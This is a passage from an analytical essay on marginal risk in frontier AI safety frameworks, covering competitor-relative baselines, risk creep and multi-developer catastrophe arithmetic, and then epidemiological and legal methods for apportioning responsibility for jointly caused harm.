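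AI companies then built the idea into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions that each dangerous capability requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists heightened marginal risk in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as one of four features that make a risk suitable for these frameworks. A risk wouldn't have this feature if the model were no more useful to an attacker than existing tools.

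Some companies went further and used their competitors' models as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

| Company | Provision in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
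| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
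| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | Asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Meta's provision is a but-for test, which gives a strange result when two companies release models that can each make the same catastrophe possible. Neither model would count as critical, because the catastrophe could still occur with the other model alone.

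Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The original committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this approach on 24 February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

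Version 3.4 defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The policy allows Anthropic to use this argument even when it judges the absolute risk from the industry to be high. In that case it has to:

- compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its decision
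- describe the benefits of going ahead
- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small.

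The policy's specific commitments about competitors now mostly require more caution. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay further work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can. None of these commitments requires a pause when competitors are careless, which is when the marginal argument matters most. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

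Anthropic also describes its previous policy as a commitment to reduce absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. This description leaves out the provision in the table above, which had been in the policy since October 2024.

OpenAI's provision may change too. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains the provision. OpenAI was still using the framework's capability thresholds on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking at each stage whether the company's protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. This check concerns absolute risk, since the result needn't depend on what a competitor has released.

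### The dispute over the baseline

The same model can have a large or small marginal risk depending on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, describes two kinds. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of company policies found that developers don't consistently specify which one they use.

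A pre-AI baseline captures everything that AI has added to a risk. Anthropic's policy uses one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also notes that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

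A developer can instead compare a new model with its previous one. This is usually the easiest comparison, because the developer can run the same tests on both. But the baseline moves with every release. If the risk starts at 100 and a developer releases five models, each 10% riskier than the last, the risk rises to about 161, although each comparison shows an increase of only 10%.

| Release | Risk | Increase over the last model | Increase over the original baseline |
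|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

A rule that no model may be more than 15% riskier than the last one would allow all five releases. A rule that no model may be more than 50% riskier than the original baseline would stop the fifth. A developer could also satisfy a stricter version of the first rule by spreading the same total increase over more releases. With 20 releases instead of five, each would add only about 2.4%.

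Using competitors' models as the baseline has the same problem, but the increases can come from any developer. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10.5%, and each can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. The Frontier Model Forum calls this *risk creep*. Its warning is notable because the Forum's members at the time were the same six companies whose provisions Williams and colleagues identified. The ICML paper similarly warns about post-AI baselines. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

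### Lowering safeguards because a rival has weaker ones

A competitor's model can also give a developer a reason to make its existing models less safe. The argument is that if attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a similar model don't make the world much safer. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, but they break it down into three judgements that a company would have to get right:

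1. The rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies struggle with the first judgement even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them. The second judgement is difficult because rivals keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's behaviour. If a company had an 80% chance of getting each of the three judgements right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time.

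For deliberate misuse, the third judgement depends on whether attackers would otherwise use the rival's model. They may not know that it can help them, or may find it hard to use. An open model, for example, can require expensive computers and technical skill. Williams and colleagues also point out that two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone, so the second may add risk even if it is no more capable than the first.

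For harms that ordinary users suffer by accident, the argument is much weaker because the number of people exposed matters. Suppose one chatbot has 10 million users and causes 5 psychotic episodes per million users, while a safer chatbot has 90 million users and causes 1 per million. Together they cause 50 + 90 = 140 episodes. If the maker of the safer chatbot lowers its safeguards to its rival's level, the total rises to 500, which is 360 more episodes even though its chatbot is no worse than the rival.

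These figures are invented, and Williams and colleagues rely mainly on reasoning rather than evidence of what companies or attackers do. Their point about exposure is still hard to dismiss, since a person who uses only one chatbot gains nothing from another being equally dangerous.

They also worry that if each company may match the least careful one, a single company can set the standard for the whole industry. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

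### When several developers could each cause the harm

Some critics reject marginal reasoning for catastrophic risks altogether. They compare an AI developer to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That risk isn't acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless.

The comparison is persuasive, but it is consistent with the added-harm view. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is 1.99%, compared with 1% if only one laboratory operates. The second laboratory therefore adds 0.99 percentage points, nearly as much as if it were the only one. Under the added-harm view, it is still responsible for almost all the risk it creates.

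The view is harder to defend when the harm is likely and any one of several developers could cause it. Suppose three companies are trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, and each is equally likely to succeed first. The first such system determines what happens, and it has a 10% chance of being safe.

With three companies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that the system is unsafe gives a total risk of 89.28%. With two companies, the chance of success is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and the total risk is 86.4%. The third company therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points to the total risk.

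| Number of developers | Total risk | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The risk a developer adds depends on how likely the catastrophe is without it, so critics' occasional argument that each of three developers must be adding about a third of the risk does not hold in general. It is nearly true when the risks are small. If each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 percentage points. If each had an 80% chance, the argument would be badly wrong, because the catastrophe would usually happen without the third developer.

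Marginal shares add up to too little when any one of several factors is enough to cause the harm. Each of the three companies can say it adds 2.88 points, since removing any one of them leaves the same two-company risk. Their marginal risks then total 8.64 points out of 89.28, so nobody answers for the remaining 80.64. Marginal shares add up to too much when a harm needs several factors together. The separate shares of the initiator and the promoter came to 178 cases, although only 98 were above the background.

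In a similar example from Williams and colleagues, a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

The three-developer calculation also leaves out three factors. If the companies use similar technology, an unsafe system at one suggests that the others' systems would be unsafe too. More competitors may make everyone hurry, in which case the third company adds more than 2.88 points. And the companies might agree to stop together, which would remove the whole 89.28%.

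### The companies' defence

Anthropic's main defence is that no single company controls the total risk. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public in other ways. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

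The three-developer calculation can show when this defence works. Suppose one of the three companies is more careful, so its system has a 30% chance of being safe instead of 10%. The total risk with all three is then about 82.7%. If the careful company withdraws, the total rises to 86.4%, because if anyone succeeds, the first to do so will be one of the less careful companies. The careful company reduces the total risk by taking part, so its marginal risk is negative.

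This holds only if the company is much safer than its rivals. With these numbers, its system would need at least a 19% chance of being safe, nearly double theirs. But Williams and colleagues warn that companies could overestimate their own safeguards and underestimate their competitors'.

The defence also requires that the careful company's presence not speed up its rivals much. If each rival's chance of success fell from 80% to 70% once the careful company withdrew, the total risk would be 81.9%, slightly lower than if it had stayed. So a modest effect on competition could defeat the defence, and that effect would be very difficult to measure.

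The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition implies that a company can't change what its rivals do. That may be true of one company acting alone on one release, but it is less true over several years of lobbying, joint standards and public warnings. Anthropic's policy requires the company to report its efforts to bring about regulation. If those efforts could succeed, some of the risk from other companies is avoidable.

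### Choosing a baseline for a particular decision

The most useful baseline is what would happen if the decision-maker chose differently, so a company, a government and a court may each need a different baseline for the same model.

A company deciding whether to weaken a safeguard against biological misuse should treat a rival's model as reducing the harm it would add only if attackers would otherwise use that model successfully. To find out, the company could check whether people it has banned get similar help elsewhere, and test whether its own model gives any extra help to someone who already has the rival's. If the harm comes from ordinary use, as with chatbots and psychosis, the company should compare its own users' outcomes with and without the safeguard, and consider the rival's model only for users who would switch to it.

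A company planning a series of releases controls all of them, so it should measure their combined effect from a fixed date. Otherwise, when it assesses the fifth release in the earlier table, it will count the effects of the first four as part of the existing risk.

A government can regulate every developer at once, so it has no reason to treat the companies' current behaviour as fixed. A pre-AI baseline is usually a better guide to what regulation could achieve. Open models are an exception, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the government decides. An open model should count as part of the baseline only for decisions made after its release.

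A court looking at one attack needs to know what that attacker would have done without the system. If he had already tried two other models and failed, their existence hardly reduces the contribution of the one that worked. If a second model open on his screen would have given him the same answer, the first model did not cause the harm under the but-for test, and the second would not have either if he had used it instead.

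## Whether harm that needs both factors can be divided

In the invented example, the added-harm view assigns 80 injuries to the promoter and 98 to the initiator, a total of 178, because the 80 that needed both factors count twice. Some people accept this total because they think each factor is a full cause of all 80 joint injuries, so the figures need not add up to 100. Others think each factor is responsible for part of a joint injury, and the parts must add up to one injury. The disagreement matters most when someone has to pay compensation. A software company might owe it for all of the joint injuries, about half of them, or none.

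### Each factor as a full cause

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described a model that explains how the total can exceed 100%. In this model, a *sufficient cause* is a set of conditions that together are enough to produce a harm. Each condition is a *component cause*, and if any one is missing, that set doesn't produce the harm. Epidemiologists usually draw a sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices.

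If neither factor ever protects anyone, the 100 injuries in the example come from three kinds of pie.

| Kind of pie | Components | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Unknown conditions | 2 |
| Initiator only | Initiator and unknown conditions | 18 |
| Joint | Initiator, promoter and unknown conditions | 80 |

All three include unknown conditions. Most people who have both factors never suffer the injury, so the two factors can't be enough by themselves.

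The *attributable fraction* of a factor is the share of cases that would not have happened without it. It is 98% for the initiator and 80% for the promoter. The unknown conditions together have a fraction of 100%, so the three fractions add up to 278%. The total has no upper limit, and if a harm always needed ten components, their fractions would add up to 1,000%.

The shares of injuries that come from each kind of pie do add up to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* presents a way to estimate these shares, called causal pie weights, from summary statistics. So we can divide 100 injuries among the ways they came about without dividing any single injury among its causes. Nancy Krieger, a social epidemiologist, has similarly argued that the causes of health in general need not add up to 100%.

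People can mistake an attributable fraction for a measure of how much scientists understand about a disease. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some have taken a fraction of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors to imply that the other 75% of the disease is unexplained. But the cases that needed a known risk factor probably needed unknown conditions too, so unknown causes may have played a part in every case.

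Fractions can also fail to add up when the two exposures don't act jointly. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30% have a different one that triples it, and nobody has both. The article calculates fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, or 54.2% in total, although the two exposures together account for only about 44% of cases. The total is too high because the formula for each exposure treats everyone without it as being at background risk, when some of them have the other exposure. Counting the cases that removing each exposure would prevent gives fractions of 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the combined share.

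In the invented example, the full-cause view and the added-harm view both connect the promoter to 80 injuries. The two views give different results when there are more causes than the harm needs. In the earlier case of the five asbestos mines, exposure at any two was enough to cause the worker's cancer. On the added-harm view, none of the owners owes anything. On the full-cause view, all five owners caused the cancer, because each pair of mines is a sufficient cause and each mine belongs to four of the ten possible pairs.

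That seems right, but the view also counts many things as causes. When the man with the grudge breaks into his former employer's network, the causes include his grudge, the software, the flaw in the network, the electricity supply and the employer's decision to put its files online. Nobody thinks the electricity company should pay, so supporters of the full-cause view need something besides causation, such as fault, to decide who should.

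### Testing for joint action

Researchers can observe how often harm occurs but not the sufficient causes (the "pies") behind it, and several combinations of sufficient causes can produce the same risks. This is partly because, as *Unraveling Causality* explains, a person responds to an exposure in exactly one way but may be at risk from none, one or several sufficient causes. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, says that estimating joint action directly from the model is mathematically impossible, but shows that researchers can set bounds on it.

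Of the 100 people who suffer the injury when they have both factors, at most 20 would also suffer it with only the initiator, and at most 2 with only the promoter. So at least 100 − 20 − 2 = 78 people suffer it only when they have both. If the groups are otherwise comparable, any lower bound above zero shows that the factors act together in at least some people.

If neither factor ever prevents the injury, a weaker test is enough. The joint excess, which adds back the background risk, only has to be above zero, and here it is 80.

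The two tests can disagree. Suppose the risk is 10 with neither factor, 30 with either one alone and 55 with both. The stricter test gives 55 − 30 − 30 = −5, which is inconclusive, while the less demanding one gives 55 − 30 − 30 + 10 = 5. Someone who denies that the factors act together would then have to claim that at least 5 of the 10 people who would suffer the harm with neither factor would escape it if they had just one of them. Such protection is plausible for a drug but much less so for asbestos.

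Neither test can rule out joint action. In the group of two people described earlier, the joint excess was zero even though one of the two illnesses needed both exposures.

Asbestos and smoking pass both tests in Hilt and colleagues' Norwegian data. The joint excess was 2,990 cancers per 100,000 people, and the stricter test gives 2,880. In their 2026 paper on apportioning responsibility, Luo and colleagues use slightly different figures from the same study. They calculate that, if neither exposure ever prevents cancer, between 67% and 79% of the cancers among people exposed to both would not have occurred without both exposures.

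Other studies suggest a smaller joint effect. Joint excess made up 68% of the extra risk in the Norwegian data. The ratios in the meta-analysis described earlier imply a share of about 31% in studies that started from patients and about 10% in studies that followed people over time. If the 10% figure is right, most of the extra risk can be assigned to smoking or asbestos alone, and only the remaining tenth is open to argument about shares.

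### The case for shares

Supporters of shares have to explain what it would mean to cause part of an injury that doesn't come in parts. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, first separates three things people mean by calling one event "more of a cause" than another. They may mean that it caused a larger part of the result, as when one company's broken contract costs someone £400 and another's costs £100. They may mean that it made a bigger difference to what happened, or that it contributed more to a result that several events caused together.

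Kaiserman argues that causing an outcome is all or nothing, but contributing to it comes in degrees. His example is two people who join hands around a tree. It makes no sense to say that one of them surrounded the tree more than the other, since they surrounded it together, but the one with longer arms contributed more to surrounding it.

His measure compares how close each cause came to being enough alone. A cause's share is the probability of the harm given that cause, divided by the sum of the same probabilities for all the causes that acted together. In his main example, a committee unanimously votes to keep old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the other three members have one each, so a majority is three of the five votes. If each of the others had an even chance of voting the same way, the probability of the injury is 87.5% given the chair's vote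 and 62.5% given an ordinary member's. The chair and one ordinary member were enough to pass the motion. Within that pair, the chair contributed 0.875/(0.875 + 0.625), or about 58%, and the member about 42%.

The measure has the odd result that a promoter's share of the harm can fall as the promoter spreads and more people are harmed. Suppose everyone with both factors is harmed and no one else is, and that one person in 100 has each factor, independently of the other. The probability of harm is then 1% given either factor, so each contributes half. Now suppose the promoter's maker sells it to everyone. Anyone with the initiator is then certain to be harmed, but the probability of harm given the promoter is still 1%. The promoter's contribution falls to 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%, while the number of people harmed rises a hundredfold. Kaiserman makes contributions relative to a context, so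 a court could choose different facts to hold fixed, but the share would then depend heavily on that choice.

Kaiserman argues that because parties can contribute to a harm in different degrees, each should be liable for only part of it. Suppose two companies neglect their old equipment and each starts a small fire that would have gone out on its own. The fires join and burn down a woman's house. Many legal systems would let her recover her whole loss from either company, and she would probably choose the richer one. Kaiserman thinks a company that contributed 40% to the damage owes 40% of the repair cost, because this part of the law is meant to correct the wrong that one party did to another.

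If each fire could have destroyed the house alone, he holds each company liable for the full loss, although the owner can collect it only once. His shares can add up to more than 100% when there are more causes than the harm needs. In the five-mine case, each mine would contribute half to any pair it belonged to, so the worker could recover up to half the loss from each owner until fully compensated.

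The obvious objection is that the owner of the house may never recover the other 60% if the second company is bankrupt. Kaiserman agrees that this would be unjust but thinks the state should put it right. He argues that the law has no more reason to take the missing money from the first company than from any other rich company. This is hard to accept because, unlike other rich companies, the first company could have prevented the whole fire by replacing its equipment, and the owner couldn't have prevented any of it.

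Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that causation is a matter of degree. He points out that ordinary thought relies heavily on this idea, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution, or which policy was more of a cause of the death toll from Covid-19. The answers matter, but in both examples the harm is a total that can be measured or counted, so one factory or policy can cause a larger part of it. One person's injury is harder to divide this way.

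### Three ways to divide 98 injuries

Even if shares make sense, someone has to choose a rule for calculating them. The invented example has 98 injuries above the background to divide.

One rule divides the 98 injuries in proportion to the harm each factor causes alone. The initiator alone adds 18 injuries and the promoter alone adds none, so the rule assigns all 98 to the initiator. It never assigns any harm to a pure promoter, however much the promoter amplifies the initiator's effect.

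Another approach uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing what a group achieves together. The factors are introduced one at a time, and each factor's share is the change it makes, averaged over every possible order. If the initiator comes first, it adds 18 and the promoter then adds 80. If the promoter comes first, it adds nothing and the initiator then adds 98. The promoter's share is (80 + 0)/2 = 40, and the initiator's is (18 + 98)/2 = 58.

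Another way to divide the 98 injuries is in proportion to the number that removing each factor would prevent. Removing the promoter would prevent 80 and removing the initiator would prevent 98, so the promoter's share is 98 × 80/178, or about 44.

| Rule | Promoter | Initiator |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to solo effects | 0 | 98 |
| Shapley value | 40 | 58 |
| In proportion to the effects of removal | 44 | 54 |

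The Shapley value also shows that the added-harm view assumes an order, because its figure of 80 is the promoter's contribution when the initiator is already present. That order fits a man who has had a grudge for years and then gets the software. But if he bought the software for his job and developed the grudge later, following the actual order would attribute none of the joint injuries to the software. The software does the same thing in both cases, which is a good reason to average over the orders if the aim is to divide the harm.

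One problem with averaging is that the result depends on how many factors we count. Suppose the promoter is two products from different companies, an AI model and a tool that connects it to the internet, and neither has any effect without the other. The 80 joint injuries now need three factors, so each factor gets a third of them, or about 26.7. The two companies together get 53.3, compared with 40 when we counted their products as one, and the initiator's share falls from 58 to 44.7, even though the injuries are the same. A real attack on a network depends on many factors, and there is no obvious correct way to count them.

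### Apportioning by response type

Luo and colleagues ask how to divide responsibility in an individual case, when a person who both smoked and worked with asbestos has already developed lung cancer.

They begin with the person's *response type*, which is whether that person would develop cancer in each of four situations (neither exposure, smoking alone, asbestos alone, and both). There are 16 such types. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, only five of them fit a person who had both exposures and developed cancer. Their main rule assigns all responsibility to an exposure that acted alone and splits it equally if both played an active part.

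| The person would fall ill with | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both exposures only | 50% | 50% |
| Smoking, whether or not there is asbestos | 100% | 0% |
| Asbestos, whether or not there is smoking | 0% | 100% |
| Either exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Neither exposure needed | 0% | 0% |

Nobody can observe a person's type. Luo and colleagues therefore define an exposure's *average causal responsibility* as its share under each type, multiplied by the probability that the patient is of that type, and added up. Smoking's share comes to:

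(risk with both + risk with smoking alone − risk with asbestos alone − background risk) / (2 × risk with both)

Swapping smoking and asbestos in the formula gives the share for asbestos. In the Norwegian data, smoking's share is 51.8%, asbestos's is 45.6% and the background's is 2.7%. In the invented example, the promoter's share is (100 + 2 − 20 − 2)/200 = 40%, the initiator's is 58% and the background's is 2%. The Shapley value gives the same division for this example.

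The formula gives a single answer even though the risks don't determine how common each type is, because that uncertainty doesn't affect each exposure's share of responsibility. Suppose we replace one person who responds only to smoking and one who responds only to asbestos with one who needs both to fall ill and one who would fall ill with either. The four risks stay the same. Each exposure goes from full responsibility for one person's illness to half the responsibility for two people's, so its total doesn't change.

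The result depends on assuming that people with different exposures are otherwise comparable and that neither exposure prevents cancer. Luo and colleagues also assume that neither exposure causes the other. That last assumption is reasonable for asbestos and smoking but often false for AI misuse, since a grudge can lead someone to look for the software, and a chatbot might encourage a grudge. The formula doesn't apply to those cases without further work.

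The equal split is also a choice, and Luo and colleagues try three other rules on the same data. Their "balanced" rule assigns more responsibility to the person's background vulnerability, and the other two assign more to smoking or to the workplace.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| Balanced | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
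| Smoking-oriented | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| Workplace-oriented | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

The share for asbestos ranges from 30% to 57%. Uncertainty about response types changes the share by only about 1.2 percentage points under either of the last two rules. The rest of the range comes from the choice of rule, so better data on cancer wouldn't reduce it.

The workplace-oriented rule assigns asbestos 20% of the responsibility even when smoking alone would have caused the person's cancer, because the employer created a hazardous environment. That 20% can't be a measure of what the asbestos did, though it may be a fair way to treat a negligent employer. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field and say that a full account of how to choose is beyond their paper's scope.

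### When contributions can be separated

Some effects in physics can be divided without such a choice. In the 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law the electrical force. Each force is the same whether or not the other is present, and the two add up to the total, so the question has an answer.

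In 1974, the biologist Richard Lewontin compared two ways for two men to build a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The 80 joint injuries are like the second wall. Alone, the initiator adds 18 injuries and the promoter adds none, but we can't use those figures to divide the 80 between them.

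*Comparing apples with oranges* (Northcott 2005) quotes Sober's explanation that causes must be "commensurable in the way they produce their effects", meaning that what each one does can be measured in a common unit. Northcott argues that a common unit is neither enough nor necessary. He imagines two bolts of lightning, one larger than the other, that strike a pool of chemicals at the same moment. Together they supply enough energy to start a reaction, but neither could have started it alone. Both bolts can be measured in units of energy, yet he sees no basis for giving the larger one more credit, because the reaction either happens or it doesn't.

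In his other example, a man calls his small dog just as a gust of wind blows it towards him. The call and the gust can't be measured in a common unit, but each moves the dog some distance by itself, so we can say which moved it further. Northcott concludes that dividing an effect between its causes depends on whether their effects are *separable*, which requires that at least one cause can produce some of the effect without the other.

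Applied to each injured person separately, this test assigns the 18 injuries that needed only the initiator to that factor. For the other 80 people, neither factor alone would have caused an injury, so the test provides no basis for unequal shares. Splitting those 80 injuries equally would produce the Shapley figures of 40 and 58. But Northcott's argument doesn't establish that each factor caused half of each injury, and it is equally consistent with each factor having caused the whole injury.

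Separability matters less when the question is about changing a factor rather than dividing an effect. A person needs both a brain and vocal cords to speak, so it is pointless to ask which contributes more to speech. But Northcott notes that a major stroke can damage speech far more than a hoarse throat does. Similarly, a health authority can compare two policies without dividing the 80 joint injuries. A safeguard that halves the promoter's added effect prevents 40 injuries, while a treatment that removes the initiator from a quarter of the group prevents 24.5.

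### Whether blame needs degrees of causation

One argument for degrees of causation is that people often deserve unequal blame for the same harm, which seems to require that some of them caused it more than others. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) reject this argument because they think unequal blame, which they accept is reasonable, can be based directly on other things that come in degrees.

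One person can be more to blame than another because he caused more harm or because he was more negligent. If two people each pour ten litres of poison into a lake, and nearly all of one person's poison evaporates first, the other is more to blame because he caused more pollution. He doesn't have to be "more of a cause" of it. Suppose instead that one director's mildly careless decisions cost a company a million dollars, another's reckless ones cost it a hundred thousand, and the company goes bankrupt. If we blame the reckless director more, Baron and colleagues say, it is because he was more negligent.

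They also argue that no single measure could serve as *the* degree of causation. A forest fire needs both oxygen and lightning. Oxygen scores higher on necessity, because no fire could have started without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. Lightning scores higher on sufficiency, because forests always contain oxygen but seldom burn. The measures also conflict in the invented example. The initiator comes closer to being sufficient alone, but a promoter that arrives later is closer in time to the injury, and some philosophers treat closeness in time as a measure of causal contribution.

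Baron and colleagues think the measures can't be combined into one overall ranking, and they cite Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of these conditions are that if everyone ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must do so too, and that no single person's ranking may always decide the result. Baron and colleagues apply the theorem to rankings produced by measures of causation instead of by people.

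This part of the argument is less convincing. Arrow's theorem applies when the only information is the order in which each person, or each measure, ranks the options. Necessity and sufficiency can be expressed as probabilities, and a weighted average of probabilities gives a complete ranking without breaking the theorem's conditions. But the facts of the fire don't determine what the weights should be, which supports the broader point that the choice depends on what the ranking is for.

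Baron and colleagues deny only that degrees of causation are needed for particular events, such as one man's cancer. They find it plausible that smoking can be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity across a whole population. So their argument counts against turning risks like those in the four-number table into a percentage of one person's injury, but not against comparing the risks.

### Shares as a rule for payment

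A supporter of shares can defend them as a fair way to pay for harm without claiming that they measure causation. An employer can pay the man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks by the hour, or according to skill, without working out how much of the wall each one built. Similarly, a court or an insurer can divide the cost of a joint injury by fault, by each party's profit, or equally.

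This seems to be the best way to understand the rules that Luo and colleagues compare. Once a court has decided that negligent employers should bear more of the cost than smokers, their method can be used to calculate what follows from that decision, but not to determine whether it was right. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* likewise considers comparing causes as a way to apportion legal responsibility, and focuses on the several things people can mean when they say one cause was more important than another.

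When two wrongdoers have to share the compensation and the facts about causation don't settle how, it is reasonable to consider which of them behaved worse. Kaiserman would object, because in an ordinary case with one wrongdoer, compensation depends on the victim's loss and not on how badly the wrongdoer behaved, and he sees no reason for blame to matter when there are two. But a case with one wrongdoer doesn't raise the question of how to divide the compensation.

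A fair division of liability can still give the parties too little incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the promoter's supplier could prevent all 80 joint injuries by adding a safeguard that costs as much as 60 injuries. The safeguard is worth adding, and a supplier who has to pay for all 80 injuries will add it, but one who pays only the Shapley share of 40 will save money by leaving it out. For both parties to have the full incentive to prevent harm, the supplier would have to be liable for 80 injuries and whoever is responsible for the initiator for 98. Their combined liability would be 178, although the victims' losses above the background are only 98.

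Dividing the victims' losses can't solve this, because the shares can't add up to more than the losses. A regulator could make up the difference with a fine. The supplier would pay the victims for 40 injuries and pay the state the cost of another 40, which would make the safeguard worth adding without compensating anyone twice for the same injury.

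## The view that responsibility stays with whoever starts the harm

Most rules for dividing liability for a joint injury make the promoter's supplier pay something. Supporters of the remaining view think the supplier should usually pay nothing if the initiator is a person's intention, because that person chose to do harm and the supplier didn't. When the man with the grudge breaks into his former employer's network, they accept that he needed the software but deny that this makes the software company responsible for the break-in.

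### Where people stop tracing causes

The best-known case for this view comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré in *Causation in the Law* (second edition, 1985). They argue that courts settle legal responsibility using distinctions people already make in everyday life, as Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992). One is between the causes of an event and its *mere conditions*, which were also necessary for it but don't count as causes. We say that a dropped match caused a fire, although the fire also needed oxygen, because oxygen is normally there and dropped matches are not.

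When people trace the cause of a harm, they also stop at voluntary acts. If someone buys petrol and burns down a shed with it, we trace the fire to him, but not usually to the shop that sold the petrol. Hart and Honoré thought people generally do this when the act is free, deliberate and informed. Lawyers call a later act of this kind an *intervening act*, and say it breaks the link between an earlier contribution and the harm.

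Acts that fall short of the standard don't break the link. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, an introduction for students, gives the example of someone who is pushed and injures another person by falling into them. It also describes the English case of *Pagett*, in which a man used a girl as a shield against the police, and an officer aiming at him shot her dead. The officer was enforcing the law, so his shot didn't relieve Pagett of responsibility.

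"Breaking the link" is an odd phrase, since the earlier contribution was necessary whatever happened later. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, offers a clearer account. Suppose one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab someone. The first person's influence on the injury runs through the second, so the second is closer to the injury. Abrams would work backwards from the injury and stop once the people already reached can bear the whole responsibility. The person who left the knife contributed, but the stabber can bear the whole responsibility, so Abrams would not need to go back that far.

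Without some limit, liability could spread very far. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) describes a woman who knows that her violent, jealous ex-boyfriend sometimes drinks at a certain bar. She agrees to meet a date there, and the ex-boyfriend turns up and beats her date. She could foresee the attack, and it wouldn't have happened if she had picked another bar. It still seems wrong to hold her liable, and an Iowa court ruled for the defendant on similar facts in 1994.

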